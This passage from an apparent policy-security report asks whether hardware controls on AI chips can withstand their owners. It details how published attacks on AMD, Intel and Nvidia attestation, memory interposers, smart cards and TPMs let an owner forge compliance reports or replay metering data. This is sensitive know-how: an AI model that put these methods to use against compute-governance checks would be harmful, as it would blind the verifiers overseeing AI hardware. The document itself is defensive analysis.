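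The published attacks forged the description of a virtual machine but not the version of the PSP's firmware. A verifier could therefore exclude chips with the known flaws by promptly raising the minimum firmware version it accepts. A chip whose owner refused the update would fail attestation, so the owner could no longer use those flaws to disable the controls without the verifier noticing.

This remedy is available only after someone has reported the flaw and AMD has fixed it. For Fabricked on Zen 5, the researchers told AMD on 3 August 2025 and AMD released the fix on 26 November:

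28 days in August + 30 in September + 31 in October + 26 in November = 115 days.

The fix for Zen 4 came on 15 December, after 134 days. During that time, every available firmware version was vulnerable, so a verifier could not have solved the problem by requiring a newer one. An owner who found the flaw independently could have completed a three-month training run before the fix existed.

The exposure lasted longer than 115 days. AMD releases its fixes to server makers, which have to prepare updates for their own machines, and operators then have to install the updates and restart. The exposure also began before the report. AMD launched the processor used in the tests on 10 October 2024, so if the flaw was there from the start, it went unfixed for 412 days.

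AMD published its bulletin on 14 April 2026, 139 days after the Zen 5 fix. Server operators could install the update during those months, but verifiers had no public explanation of why it mattered. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud companies need early access to a fix to install it but are also the potential attackers, and that their customers find out last. With an on-chip control, an owner could use early access to compare the old and new firmware, identify the flaw and exploit it on machines not yet updated.

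A verifier can reduce this risk by requiring the newest firmware within a fixed period, such as 30 days, whether or not the manufacturer has announced a flaw. Honest owners would lose some working time, since updating a server's firmware means restarting it. The rule would also depend on the manufacturer releasing fixes quickly. When the researchers published Mior, AMD did not plan to give server makers the motherboard firmware with the fix until December.

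Once a server has the new firmware, its attestations are more trustworthy, but the verifier still cannot tell whether the owner falsified earlier workload records.

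## How stolen attestation keys undid Intel SGX and TDX

The attacks on AMD's start-up sequence made a genuine security processor sign false statements. An owner who copies an attestation key no longer needs the processor and can sign whatever the verifier expects. Researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys from Intel's processors since 2018, at first with software alone and since 2025 with cheap devices inserted into a server's memory slots.

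TDX runs confidential virtual machines. Intel's older TEE, SGX (Software Guard Extensions), protects only one part of a program, the enclave.

### How one leaked key could vouch for many machines

In August 2018, two academic teams, one of them at KU Leuven in Belgium, published Foreshadow, an attack on SGX that required only the ability to run software on the machine. It exploited the way processors save time by starting work on later instructions before they finish checking whether earlier ones are allowed. If a program tried to read data inside an enclave, the processor would block it, but it might first compute briefly with the secret value if a copy was in its fastest cache. That computation left traces in the cache, and the program could work out the value by timing its own memory accesses.

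The teams used Foreshadow to attack the quoting enclave, an Intel program that holds a machine's attestation key and signs statements for every other enclave. With the stolen key, they could certify that any program was running in a genuine enclave, even if it was running unprotected on a computer without SGX.

Intel's privacy design made the leak worse. Intel had sorted its processors into large groups in which each chip had its own private key but all shared one public key. A verifier could confirm that a member of the group had signed a statement but, in the most private mode, could not tell which member or whether two statements came from the same one. An owner who broke one chip and stole its key could therefore use it to sign for a thousand unprotected machines, and the verifier could not distinguish them from a thousand genuine ones.

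### Renewing the keys

Intel issued microcode that clears the cache when the processor leaves an enclave, but keys might already have leaked. Revoking them one by one would have missed most thefts, because a verifier can revoke a stolen key only after learning that it was stolen, and a careful thief doesn't publish the key.

Intel could instead replace every key at once. SGX derives its keys partly from the version number of the processor's security code, so an updated processor could compute secrets that the vulnerable version could not. Intel used these secrets to give updated machines new attestation keys, and its attestation service marked machines with the old keys as out of date. Verifiers that accepted only the new keys were protected even if an old key had been stolen without anyone noticing.

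The renewed keys stayed secure only until the next leak. In 2020, an attack called SGAxe extracted attestation keys from machines that Intel's service classed as fully updated, and in 2022 another, ÆPIC Leak, extracted them through an unrelated flaw. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists further software attacks, including Downfall on SGX in 2023 and TDXdown and Heckler on TDX in 2024. Not all of these attacks exposed attestation keys, but after each one that did, forged statements looked the same as true ones until Intel renewed the keys.

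### When the secret in the fuses leaks

Renewal works only if the secret from which the chip derives its keys is still safe. In August 2024, Mark Ermolov of the security company Positive Technologies announced that he and his colleagues had extracted SGX's two root keys from the fuses of an Intel Gemini Lake processor, a low-power chip for inexpensive computers and embedded devices.

Intel replied that the researchers had needed physical access to machines that lacked fixes for old vulnerabilities, some dating from 2017. It also said that the extracted provisioning key was encrypted, and that breaking the encryption would compromise only that one machine. Ermolov agreed that the key was encrypted but pointed out that all chips of the same design share the key that encrypts it. Anyone who obtained that shared key would need much less work to compromise each further chip.

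Gemini Lake was never a platform for confidential cloud computing, so the practical damage was small. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that is more serious for servers. It uses only software to extract the root seed from which EPYC Milan, the server version of AMD's Zen 3, derives its attestation keys. AMD's chips use a different key for each firmware version, so an owner with the seed could presumably compute the key for a version the chip had never run.

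That weakens the best remedy for AMD's start-up flaws, which was to raise the minimum firmware version. The owner could keep the vulnerable firmware and sign attestations as if the chip had the new version. The verifier would have to reject that chip permanently. If it couldn't tell which owners had used the attack, it might have to reject every Milan processor. The identity key fused into each H100 would create the same problem if anyone extracted it.

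### Two savings in memory encryption

A server's memory modules plug into sockets on the motherboard, so anyone who can open the case can place a circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its socket. All data passing between the processor and that module then crosses the interposer.

Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020) that an attacker watching the memory bus could learn an enclave's secrets even when its data was encrypted, because the memory addresses it used were not. They estimated that the setup cost around $170,000. Some companies that relied on TEEs later argued that physical attacks required expensive laboratories.

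By then, Intel was changing its memory encryption in a way that made interposers more useful. The original SGX, on desktop and laptop processors, protected only a small amount of memory, but thoroughly. Each write received a new version number, which changed the encrypted result, and the processor checked on reading that the number was the latest. Server customers wanted to protect far more memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel raised the limit from 512 MB to 1 TB by adopting a simpler scheme that saved space and time.

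The first saving was to make encryption repeatable, so that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. Suppose a control stores a 1 at a certain address when its licence is valid and a 0 when the licence has expired. The owner cannot decrypt either value, but if the block reads `7F3A` while the licence is valid and `C21D` after it expires, the owner learns what each one means. (Real blocks are 16 bytes long, and this works only if the rest of the block stays the same.) With enough known values, the owner has a dictionary for translating encrypted data without the key.

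The second was to give up freshness, the assurance that data read from memory is the version last written. Suppose a meter has an allowance of 100 hours and writes 99 after the first hour. An owner who can stop that write, or put the old encrypted block back, makes the meter read 100 again. The old block decrypts correctly because it was once genuine. An owner who repeated this every hour would never run out of hours, even if the metering program had no bugs.

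### WireTap and Battering RAM

Researchers published the first two cheap attacks on this scheme in autumn 2025. Both worked on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4, an older type of memory.

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploited the repeatable encryption. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* describes a passive interposer, which only records traffic, built from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the team obtained a working SGX signing key in under 45 minutes and that Intel's own verification software accepted the statements they forged with it. The team also used a forged statement to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its contracts private, and the network sent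 them the seed for its encryption.

Battering RAM used an active interposer, which changes what reaches the memory. KU Leuven, whose researchers built the module with colleagues at the University of Birmingham, says it cost less than 50 euros. The device made two addresses point to the same place in memory. The attackers could then capture an enclave's encrypted data through one address and replace it through the other, which let them read and write inside SGX's protected memory.

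*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* names repeatable encryption as the root cause of all the 2025 attacks. Repeatable encryption fully explains the passive attacks, but Battering RAM also depended on the processor accepting old data as current. Randomising the encryption without adding a freshness check would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### How TEE.fail took the key behind both SGX and TDX

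Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which is faster and harder to record. In October 2025, the WireTap team and colleagues announced TEE.fail, an attack that records DDR5 traffic, again for under $1,000. They soldered the interposer with simple tools and captured the traffic with outdated laboratory equipment not designed for the task.

The equipment could monitor only one memory channel, and a server running TDX has 16. So the researchers modified the operating system to place the data they wanted on the monitored channel and to make the processor fetch it from memory instead of its cache. An owner has the time and access to change both the hardware and the operating system, which would be hard for a burglar who is only briefly in the server room. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) relays a report that the attack takes about three minutes.

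Their target was an Intel program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave, whose key certifies the attestation keys of both SGX and TDX. Its signatures combine a private key *d* with a secret number *k* that the program uses only once. If *z* is the fingerprint of the message, the signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*

in arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed public number. Everything except *k* and *d* is public, so anyone who learns *k* can compute

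*d* = (*sk* − *z*)/*r*.

The program handles *k* a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to look up a value in a small table in memory. Because the encryption is repeatable, the researchers could see which entry the program had fetched, and its position in the table revealed the bits. With four-bit groups, for example, the table has 16 entries, and 64 observed look-ups give all 256 bits of *k*. The researchers needed only one signature to recover the private key.

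The team could then certify attestation keys they had made themselves and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. The stolen key came from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's best rating, so a verifier would have seen a valid signature, a current version and the expected fingerprint, and would have had no reason to investigate.

Protecting Intel's signing programs better would not have been enough. In a separate test, Chuang and colleagues read a private key directly from Secret's own enclave, without attacking the attestation system, and so obtained the network's master key. They also attacked AMD's newest SEV-SNP servers and took signing keys from ordinary encryption software inside a confidential virtual machine. The keys belonged to the customer's software, so AMD's attestation key was not stolen. But a workload meter in such a machine would also have to sign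 its reports, and an owner who copied its signing key could forge them.

### Whose key opened Nvidia's attestation

TEE.fail also defeated the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs without taking a key from one. The researchers passed off a genuine attestation report from a GPU in another computer as their own.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network for running software in TDX virtual machines. An application built with dstack sends its users two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Users rely on the processor's report to show that the software is trustworthy, and they rely on that software to fetch the second report from the GPU it is using. If the processor's report is forged, the software can fetch the second report from a GPU it isn't using. The team ran a chatbot interface and a programming tool without any TEE protection,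 and both passed Nvidia's check.

A borrowed report and a stolen GPU key would affect a control very differently. The table assumes the owner has already forged the processor's attestation.

| Control | Owner borrows another GPU's report | Owner has copied a GPU's own key |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check inside the GPU | Still limits the GPU | Still limits the GPU, but an owner who removed it another way could hide the removal |
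| Location report signed by the GPU | A timed, signed reply exposes the distance | A small device can reply from a permitted country |
| Workload record signed by the GPU | True, but about the wrong GPU | The owner can write any record |
| Workload record signed in the processor's virtual machine | The owner can write any record | The owner can write any record |

So the published attack leaves a control inside the GPU mostly intact. A borrowed report accurately describes the GPU that signed it, and that GPU cannot sign as a different GPU. A verifier with a complete register of GPUs could demand a separate report from each one, and the owner could not substitute a borrowed report for a missing one. The attack does far more damage to designs that rely on the processor to attest to what the GPU is doing.

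*PAL*M* (2026) is one such design. It would let developers use attestations from TDX and an H100 to prove properties of large AI models. It relies on both chips being secure, and its threat model excludes interposers and swapped GPUs, the two methods an owner would try first to make false claims about a model.

### How DDRop makes memory forget

The active attacks of 2025 relied on redirecting memory addresses, which DDR5's new command format prevents. DDRop, which researchers at KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed in September 2026, discards writes instead. Its interposer makes the memory module reject a command and blocks the resulting error signal, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) compares the encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone stops you from writing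 a new line, you later find the old one and cannot tell that it is out of date.

The parts cost $159 per device when the team built ten, excluding labour and research. An attacker can install the board in minutes, and it runs at the memory's full speed, whereas the TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down, which made that attack easier to notice. The attacker also needs control of the server's software, but needs physical access only once, to install the board. The rest of the attack is done in software.

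On TDX, the researchers discarded the writes that should have blanked a new page table, the list that tells a virtual machine which parts of memory it may use. The old contents, which they had prepared, stayed in place and gave their own virtual machine access to any address. One use of this access was to switch on debugging in someone else's virtual machine, copy its data and restore the original settings. Each attempt to switch on debugging had a 50% chance of success, and the attack worked in TDX's default mode.

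In the other attack, which matters more for on-chip controls, they started a virtual machine containing software of their choice and replaced its recorded fingerprint with that of an approved program. TDX then signed the false fingerprint with its genuine key. An owner could use this to run an altered workload meter that attested as the original, much as with AMD's start-up flaws. AMD could repair those flaws with firmware. However, SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that no simple software patch can stop DDRop, and that its effect on SEV-SNP is more limited.

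The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first attack to alter protected data on an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading it. The team has released its circuit designs and code, so other attackers will not have to repeat the research.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Memory type** | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
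| **What the interposer does** | Records traffic | Redirects addresses | Records traffic | Discards writes |
| **Cost of the hardware** | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | $159 |
| **Main result on Intel servers** | SGX attestation key | Reading and writing in SGX memory | Key behind SGX and TDX attestation | False fingerprint in a TDX report |
| **What attestation still showed** | A valid signature | A valid signature, if the attacker used the access to take a key | A valid signature and "UpToDate" status | A valid signature and approved software |
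| **Repair for existing servers** | None | Optional integrity mode gives some protection | None | None that stops an owner forging the fingerprint |

An inspector would have a better chance of catching DDRop than TEE.fail, because DDRop's board must be in the server whenever someone wants to falsify a new virtual machine. With TEE.fail, the owner can remove the interposer after copying the key and keep signing false reports for as long as verifiers accept the key.

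These attacks also weaken Ansari's argument that laboratory methods don't scale to thousands of chips. Suppose the verifier expects a different key from each of 1,000 servers, which together hold 8,000 GPUs. A technician who needs half an hour per server, including opening and closing it, could take every key in 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. Fitting every server with a DDRop board would cost $159,000 in parts, about $20 per GPU. A large owner could easily do either.

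### Why the makers exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD confirmed the findings but did not treat them as faults in their products. Intel said that its memory encryption provides only limited secrecy against attackers with physical access and does not protect against their altering or replaying data. It had stated these limits in a 2021 paper, *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, and it declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel maintained this position for the newer servers in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Nvidia's threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

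This is a reasonable position for a company renting computers from a large cloud provider. Flashbots, a research organisation that develops trading systems for Ethereum, gives the example of a business that signs a contract with Google, trusts Google to guard its own buildings, and can sue if something goes wrong. Google would be risking its whole cloud business to read one customer's data. Other tenants and remote hackers cannot install an interposer, and few administrators could do so unnoticed. Rezabek (2026) observes that in an ordinary cloud, one company usually runs both the hardware and the software that manages it, or has contracts with those who do, so the boundary the researchers attacked does not separate hostile parties.

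De Meulemeester and colleagues object that chipmakers promote confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider. They list people who could get the few minutes needed with a server, including rogue technicians, couriers and officials with a legal order. A cloud customer might still decide that this risk is small.

That case is much harder to make for some blockchain systems, which anyone may join by showing a valid attestation. BuilderNet, for example, uses TDX to stop its operators from exploiting the private trading orders they process, worth millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could use TEE.fail to read secret settings and trade ahead of customers undetected. The operators are strangers who own their machines, can profit from cheating and have no contract with those customers.

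The owner of a chip with an on-chip control is in a similar position. The verifier can rely less on legal recourse than Google's customers can, because a court case requires evidence and the forged attestations would show perfect compliance. If the owner is a foreign state, the verifier may have no court to go to.

When researchers reported Foreshadow, Intel had to repair it and renew the keys, because customers had paid for protection against software attacks. Chip makers exclude interposer attacks from their threat models, so a verifier who builds a control on today's TEEs has no claim to a repair when the next such attack appears.

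### What a repair would cost

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption hardware in existing processors with microcode. It could renew the attestation keys, as it did after Foreshadow, but that fix would not last long, because an owner could put the interposer back and take the new key the same way.

Intel recommends an optional setting for its newer server processors, called cryptographic integrity, against attacks like Battering RAM. In this mode, the processor stores a short code with each piece of data that reveals whether someone has altered it or used the wrong encryption key. This would have protected other people's virtual machines from the changes that DDRop made. But a verifier needs protection from the virtual machine's own owner. An owner who falsifies their machine is working under that machine's key, so the codes match, and De Meulemeester and colleagues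 say that the forged fingerprint works in this mode too.

A full repair would restore the memory protection of the original SGX, which Intel gave up because of its memory overhead. Processors handle memory in lines of 64 bytes. If each line needs an 8-byte version number and an 8-byte check code, the overhead is 16/64, or 25%. Protecting 1 TB of memory would then take another 256 GB.

There are too many version numbers to keep on the chip, so they also need protection from replay. The usual solution is a tree in which each record protects eight records on the level below, and only the top one must stay on the chip. A terabyte contains 2⁴⁰/2⁶ = 2³⁴ lines, and each level divides the number by eight, or 2³, so the tree needs 34/3, rounded up to 12 levels, compared with 8 for the 512 MB of the older design. In the worst case, each read from a terabyte of memory would require a dozen more. Caching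 the upper levels avoids most of these extra reads, and engineers can shrink the version numbers and codes, but cloud customers would still lose speed and memory to protection that few of them need.

Some TEE users have turned to checking where the machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to show that a confidential virtual machine runs in a known data centre, and some blockchain systems plan to accept only listed processors known to be in secure buildings. Intel encourages this, saying that platform owners can use their machines' certificates to prove which machines they control. Checking location works well when the verifier trusts the building's owner. But if the data centre belongs to the owner under suspicion, proving that the processor is inside only confirms that the owner has physical access to it.

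A list of approved processors has one use against a dishonest owner, which is to let a verifier notice if one machine's key is used to attest for a thousand machines. This is possible because Intel's newer certificates, unlike the group signatures that Foreshadow exploited, can distinguish one machine from another. To avoid detection, the owner would have to extract a key from every server, which takes more time and involves more people who might reveal the scheme.

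Chipmakers can also sell stronger physical protection to the customers who need it. AMD's Versal chips are used in defence systems and critical infrastructure, and the company has announced versions with a layer of sensors bonded over the back of the silicon. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, these versions will not start if someone tampers with or removes that layer. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD says the chips will not be tamper-proof. The sensors protect the chip itself, so any secret the chip sends to ordinary memory would still need separate protection.

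The cheapest repair for an on-chip control is probably to keep all its secrets out of removable memory. A cloud TEE has to protect a terabyte of memory because customers put whole databases in it, but a licence meter needs only a counter, a few keys and a small program, which could fit in memory on the chip itself at little cost. Data-centre GPUs already have an advantage because their main memory is inside the same package as the processor, with no socket for an interposer. An owner who wanted to read or replay the control's data would first have to open the package.

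## How smart cards and hardware security modules hold up when opened

Most processors have little inside the package to stop an owner who opens it, but smart cards and hardware security modules are designed to resist this. A smart card keeps its secrets in a single chip, like the one in a bank card or a phone's SIM. A hardware security module is a larger device, often a sealed circuit board, that stores keys and uses them on request, for example when a bank checks a PIN typed into a cash machine. How well these devices have held up gives an idea of how much an AI chip would gain from similar defences.

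### How a device detects an intruder

The IBM 4758, a plug-in card for banks' computers, combined most of the known defences. IBM wrapped the electronics in a urethane sheet containing four overlapping zigzag conductors, and embedded the sheet in a chemically similar resin. An attacker who cut or dissolved the resin would probably break a conductor, which would cause the module to erase its keys.

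The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* describes other sensors that protected against attacks that bypassed this mesh. Memory chips cooled below about −20°C can hold their contents for minutes without power, long enough for an attacker to break through the outer layers, so the 4758 erased its keys when the temperature fell. A radiation sensor guarded against X-rays, which can have a similar effect on memory. Aluminium shielding and a filter on the power supply weakened the electrical signals that might reveal a key while the module was using it.

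A battery keeps a hardware security module's sensors working when the computer is off. In 1996, a small lithium cell could already maintain a low-power memory chip for ten years, so an enclosure could detect tampering even in a shipping crate. A smart card normally has no battery and can respond only while it has power. Its sensors may check that the chip's protective top layer is still present, watch for light under an opaque coating, or detect an abnormal voltage or clock speed.

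Sensors are useful only if they stay on. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, describe a family of smart-card processors with a circuit to detect an unusually slow clock, because attackers slow the clock to step through a program one instruction at a time. But the clock also fluctuated whenever a card powered up normally. This caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the detector, and few application programmers turned it back on.

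### What it takes to open a chip

Anderson and Kuhn adopted IBM's classification of attackers. Class I attackers are clever outsiders with modest equipment, who usually exploit an existing weakness. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised training and, often, advanced tools. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists and buy the best equipment. A large AI company or a state would belong to class III.

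The boundaries between the classes were already weak in 1996. Anderson and Kuhn exposed a working smart-card chip with $30 worth of tools and materials from a pharmacy. A focused ion beam workstation cost several million dollars, but attackers could rent one. A Cambridge laboratory had reconstructed the layout of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and such work typically used up about six chips. A senior official at a military agency told Anderson and Kuhn that designers could not keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent and could only impose cost and delay.

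In February 2010, the security engineer Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he had broken into a well-protected chip from Infineon's SLE 66 family. Manufacturers used chips from this family in satellite television equipment, the Xbox 360 and Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs). A TPM is a security component, found in most modern computers, that stores keys and can sign attestations about the software a computer has started.

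The Infineon chip had a fine wire mesh, light sensors and software traps, and it encrypted information everywhere except in its processing core. Breaking the mesh would disable the chip, and its security depended on nobody being able to reach the core any other way. Tarnovsky mapped the mesh and bridged its circuits so that he could make holes 3 microns wide without interrupting them. He then read the unencrypted instructions as they passed through the core of the working chip.

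Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010) reported that the project took six months and would have cost about $200,000 commercially. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, gave the time as about nine months and the price of electron microscope time as $350 an hour. Once Tarnovsky had worked out the method, he needed six or seven hours per chip. If he used the microscope for all seven hours and every attempt succeeded, attacking 1,000 chips would cost

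$200,000/1,000 + 7 × $350 = $2,650 per chip.

That is a small fraction of the price of a data-centre GPU, though attacking a GPU would cost more. Tarnovsky (2010), in *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor*, listed circuit features below 220 nanometres among the difficulties, and an H100's features are many times smaller. The H100's security processor is also part of a much larger and more expensive chip.

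*Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked* (Robertson, 2010) reports that Infineon said it had known this type of attack was possible and called the risk manageable because "you are just attacking one computer". That was a reasonable answer for someone worried about a stolen laptop, but Tarnovsky said his technique would work on the whole family of chips.

### What an owner can gain from a ruined chip

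Tarnovsky ruined many chips while learning how to attack one, but he had bought them in bulk for pennies each. Ruining data-centre GPUs would cost far more. Whether the owner would consider it worthwhile depends on what they gain from each ruined GPU.

| What the owner obtains | What it is good for afterwards |
|---|---|
| A key unique to the opened chip | Signing false reports in that chip's name |
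| A secret that all chips of the design share | A class break, if other protections depend on that secret |
| The chip's layout, or a flaw in its read-only code | Finding a cheaper attack that leaves other chips intact |

The last two rows favour the attacker, because ruining a few GPUs could give access to all the others. According to Anderson and Kuhn, designers of nuclear weapons expect a similar trade, in which a hostile government sacrifices some stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that works.

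Giving each GPU a unique key limits what an owner gains by extracting one. Suppose an owner destroys GPU A to copy its key, then removes the control from GPU B in a way that B's own attestation would reveal. The owner can claim that B is broken and use A's key to sign the reports for B's work. The owner must destroy one GPU for each one freed this way, and half of the GPUs involved appear to have failed. In a fleet of ten thousand, ordinary breakdowns might hide a few dozen such failures but not several thousand. A verifier who asked to inspect broken GPUs might also notice the deception, because the owner could produce only the opened remains of A.

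This protection fails if the owner can copy a key and then return the chip to use. The attack on the Infineon chip came close to that, because the chip kept running while Tarnovsky read its secrets.

### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for devices that store and use cryptographic keys. The current version, FIPS 140-3, is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It has four security levels, and AMD's *Physical Security* (2024) summarises what each level adds.

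| Level | Main physical requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the internal parts |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that resists probing through openings and erases secrets if someone tampers with a cover or door; features or tests for abnormal voltage and temperature |
| 4 | Detection and erasure over the whole enclosure, and protection against induced faults |

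Only Level 4 comes close to addressing the threat from an owner with unlimited private access. A Level 2 seal depends on someone inspecting it later, and a Level 3 device may not detect an attacker who drills through a wall instead of opening its covers. According to DataLocker, a maker of encrypted storage, the previous version of the standard required Level 4 modules to detect penetration from any direction with very high probability.

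According to the chip-security company Rambus, the previous version, FIPS 140-2, set no specific requirement for resisting side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. FIPS 140-3 gives these attacks more weight. The ISO/IEC standard *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2016) sets out tests for Levels 3 and 4. NIST has since replaced the general list of approved tests with its own, according to *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020). A verifier would therefore need to know both a device's level and which tests it had passed.

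A high physical rating is also little evidence that the commands a device accepts are safe. The IBM 4758 was the first device to reach Level 4, and in 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Richard Clayton and Mike Bond, extracted its keys without touching the casing.

### How the IBM 4758 exported its own keys

Banks ran IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture on the 4758. This software let keys leave the module only when encrypted under another key, called an exporter key. *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes how Clayton and Bond combined permitted commands to export a bank's most valuable keys under an exporter key they could work out.

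The software allowed a user to create thousands of related keys for DES, an older cipher with 56-bit keys. Finding any one of them revealed all the others. A search for one particular key would take 2⁵⁵ guesses on average, half of the 2⁵⁶ possibilities. The researchers made 2¹⁴ = 16,384 related keys, and with that many scattered among the possibilities, the first turns up after about 2⁵⁶/2¹⁴ = 2⁴² guesses on average. Their $995 circuit board tested 33.33 million keys per second, so finding a key took on average

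2⁴² / 33,330,000 ≈ 132,000 seconds ≈ 37 hours.

The most valuable keys used triple DES, a stronger version of DES whose keys have two halves, and the software would not export them under a single DES key. But users could swap halves between keys, so the researchers could assemble an acceptable exporter key from halves they could find by searching. They expected the two searches this required to take just over two days.

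The attacker needed ten minutes with the module and the access rights of one corrupt security officer. Banks normally split important keys among three officers so that none of them could misuse a key alone, but the software let one officer bypass this rule. No sensor tripped, because nobody had interfered with the hardware. Clayton and Bond thought the activity would probably go unnoticed, since banks kept poor records of the commands sent to these modules.

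Finextra, a financial-technology news site, reported that a US agency had validated the physical security of these devices but not their software. The University of Cambridge, which valued the 4758 at about $4,000, said only modules running IBM's banking software were vulnerable. IBM released a new version that blocked each technique. As of November 2001, the university still knew of no successful physical attack on the 4758.

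A sealed licence meter could have the same weakness. It would need commands to load a licence, restore a count after a repair and perhaps transfer an allowance to a replacement chip. An owner would look for a sequence of these commands that gave the chip unlimited hours, and an inspector would find the casing undamaged.

### A timing flaw in certified TPMs

Certification can also miss an attack that it is supposed to cover. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, measured how long several TPMs took to sign messages. The timings revealed the private keys of two, Intel's version, which runs as firmware in the chipset, and a separate chip from STMicroelectronics. The STMicroelectronics chip had a FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificate and had passed evaluation under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, against requirements that explicitly included timing attacks.

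TEE.fail recovered the whole of *k*, the secret number used to create a single signature, whereas this attack needed only a little information about the *k* used for each of many signatures. Both TPMs signed slightly faster when *k* began with several zeros, so an attacker who timed the signatures could pick out those with a small *k*.

Suppose the attacker keeps only signatures whose *k* starts with four zero bits. Each one provides roughly four bits of information about the 256-bit private key, so the attacker needs at least 256/4 = 64 of them. In practice, 78 were enough to recover the key 92% of the time. Only one *k* in 16 starts with four zeros, so the attacker had to collect about

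78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures.

| Target | Access | Signatures needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel firmware TPM | Administrator rights on the computer | 1,248 | 4 minutes |
| STMicroelectronics chip | Administrator rights on the computer | About 40,000 | 80 minutes |
| Intel firmware TPM in a private-network server | Another computer on the local network | About 44,000 | About 5 hours |

None of these attacks opens or damages anything, so an owner who used one to copy an attestation key could still show an inspector an undamaged TPM. The researchers told Intel about the problem on 1 February 2019, and Intel released a firmware update on 12 November, 284 days later. STMicroelectronics produced a new version of its chip that resisted the attack. Owners who could not update an old chip would have to replace it.

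Moghimi and colleagues noted that this was the second time a Common Criteria evaluation had failed to ensure the expected security in TPMs, after an earlier case in which Infineon chips generated predictable keys. They recommended evaluating products continuously, since a certificate reflects what testers knew when they issued it. A control would have to survive several years of new attacks, and its verifier would need to be able to withdraw approval from chips already in use.

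### Enclosing a hot accelerator

Smart cards and banking modules produce little heat. Anderson and Kuhn advised making a protected module as small as possible, because sealing limits how much heat it can lose and larger packages cost more and cause more false alarms. An earlier IBM design, µABYSS, wrapped 260 square centimetres of circuitry in four layers of fine wire and set it in hard epoxy.

A rough calculation shows why nobody could simply wrap an AI accelerator the same way. Suppose heat has to escape through 260 square centimetres of resin, 5 millimetres thick, with a thermal conductivity of 0.25 watts per metre per degree, a plausible value for plain resin. The layer then carries

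0.25 × 0.026 / 0.005 = 1.3 watts per degree of temperature difference.

If its heat had to escape through the resin, an accelerator drawing 700 watts would be about 540 degrees hotter than the outside. With resin that conducted heat four times as well, the difference would still be about 135 degrees. The heat therefore has to leave through metal or a liquid that crosses the protective barrier. A designer could build the metal cooling plate into the barrier, but would then have to detect someone drilling through the plate or reaching in through the coolant connections.

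An accelerator's demand for current can change abruptly as it moves between calculating and waiting for data. This disturbs the supply voltage, and a sensitive detector might also mistake that disturbance for an attack. Anderson and Kuhn found that many devices avoided such false alarms by ignoring brief voltage changes, which let attackers defeat the protection with very short disturbances. The RP2350's glitch detectors, described earlier, also missed faults that their designers had wanted to catch.

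False alarms matter more in a large fleet. If each of 10,000 enclosures wrongly erased its keys once every ten years, there would be 1,000 false alarms a year. The verifier couldn't tell these from failed break-ins, so an owner could practise breaking into a few dozen accelerators and report the erasures as ordinary faults. The verifier could demand the return of every erased unit for examination, but that would mean shipping, opening and replacing 1,000 units a year.

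Repairs give the owner a legitimate reason to open the enclosure. Anderson and Kuhn noted that a service engineer could disable the tamper protection of a bank's security module on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks accepted this risk because they supervised service visits closely. In an AI data centre, however, the technicians work for the owner. The verifier could send its own technicians or require the owner to replace a faulty unit without opening it.

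Swapping works better with small units. If 5% of accelerators fail each year (an illustrative rate) and eight share an enclosure, the share of enclosures with at least one failure is

1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%.

Each swap would also take up to seven working accelerators out of service. Sealing each accelerator separately avoids this but leaves the fast links between them unprotected, so the owner can read or alter the traffic.

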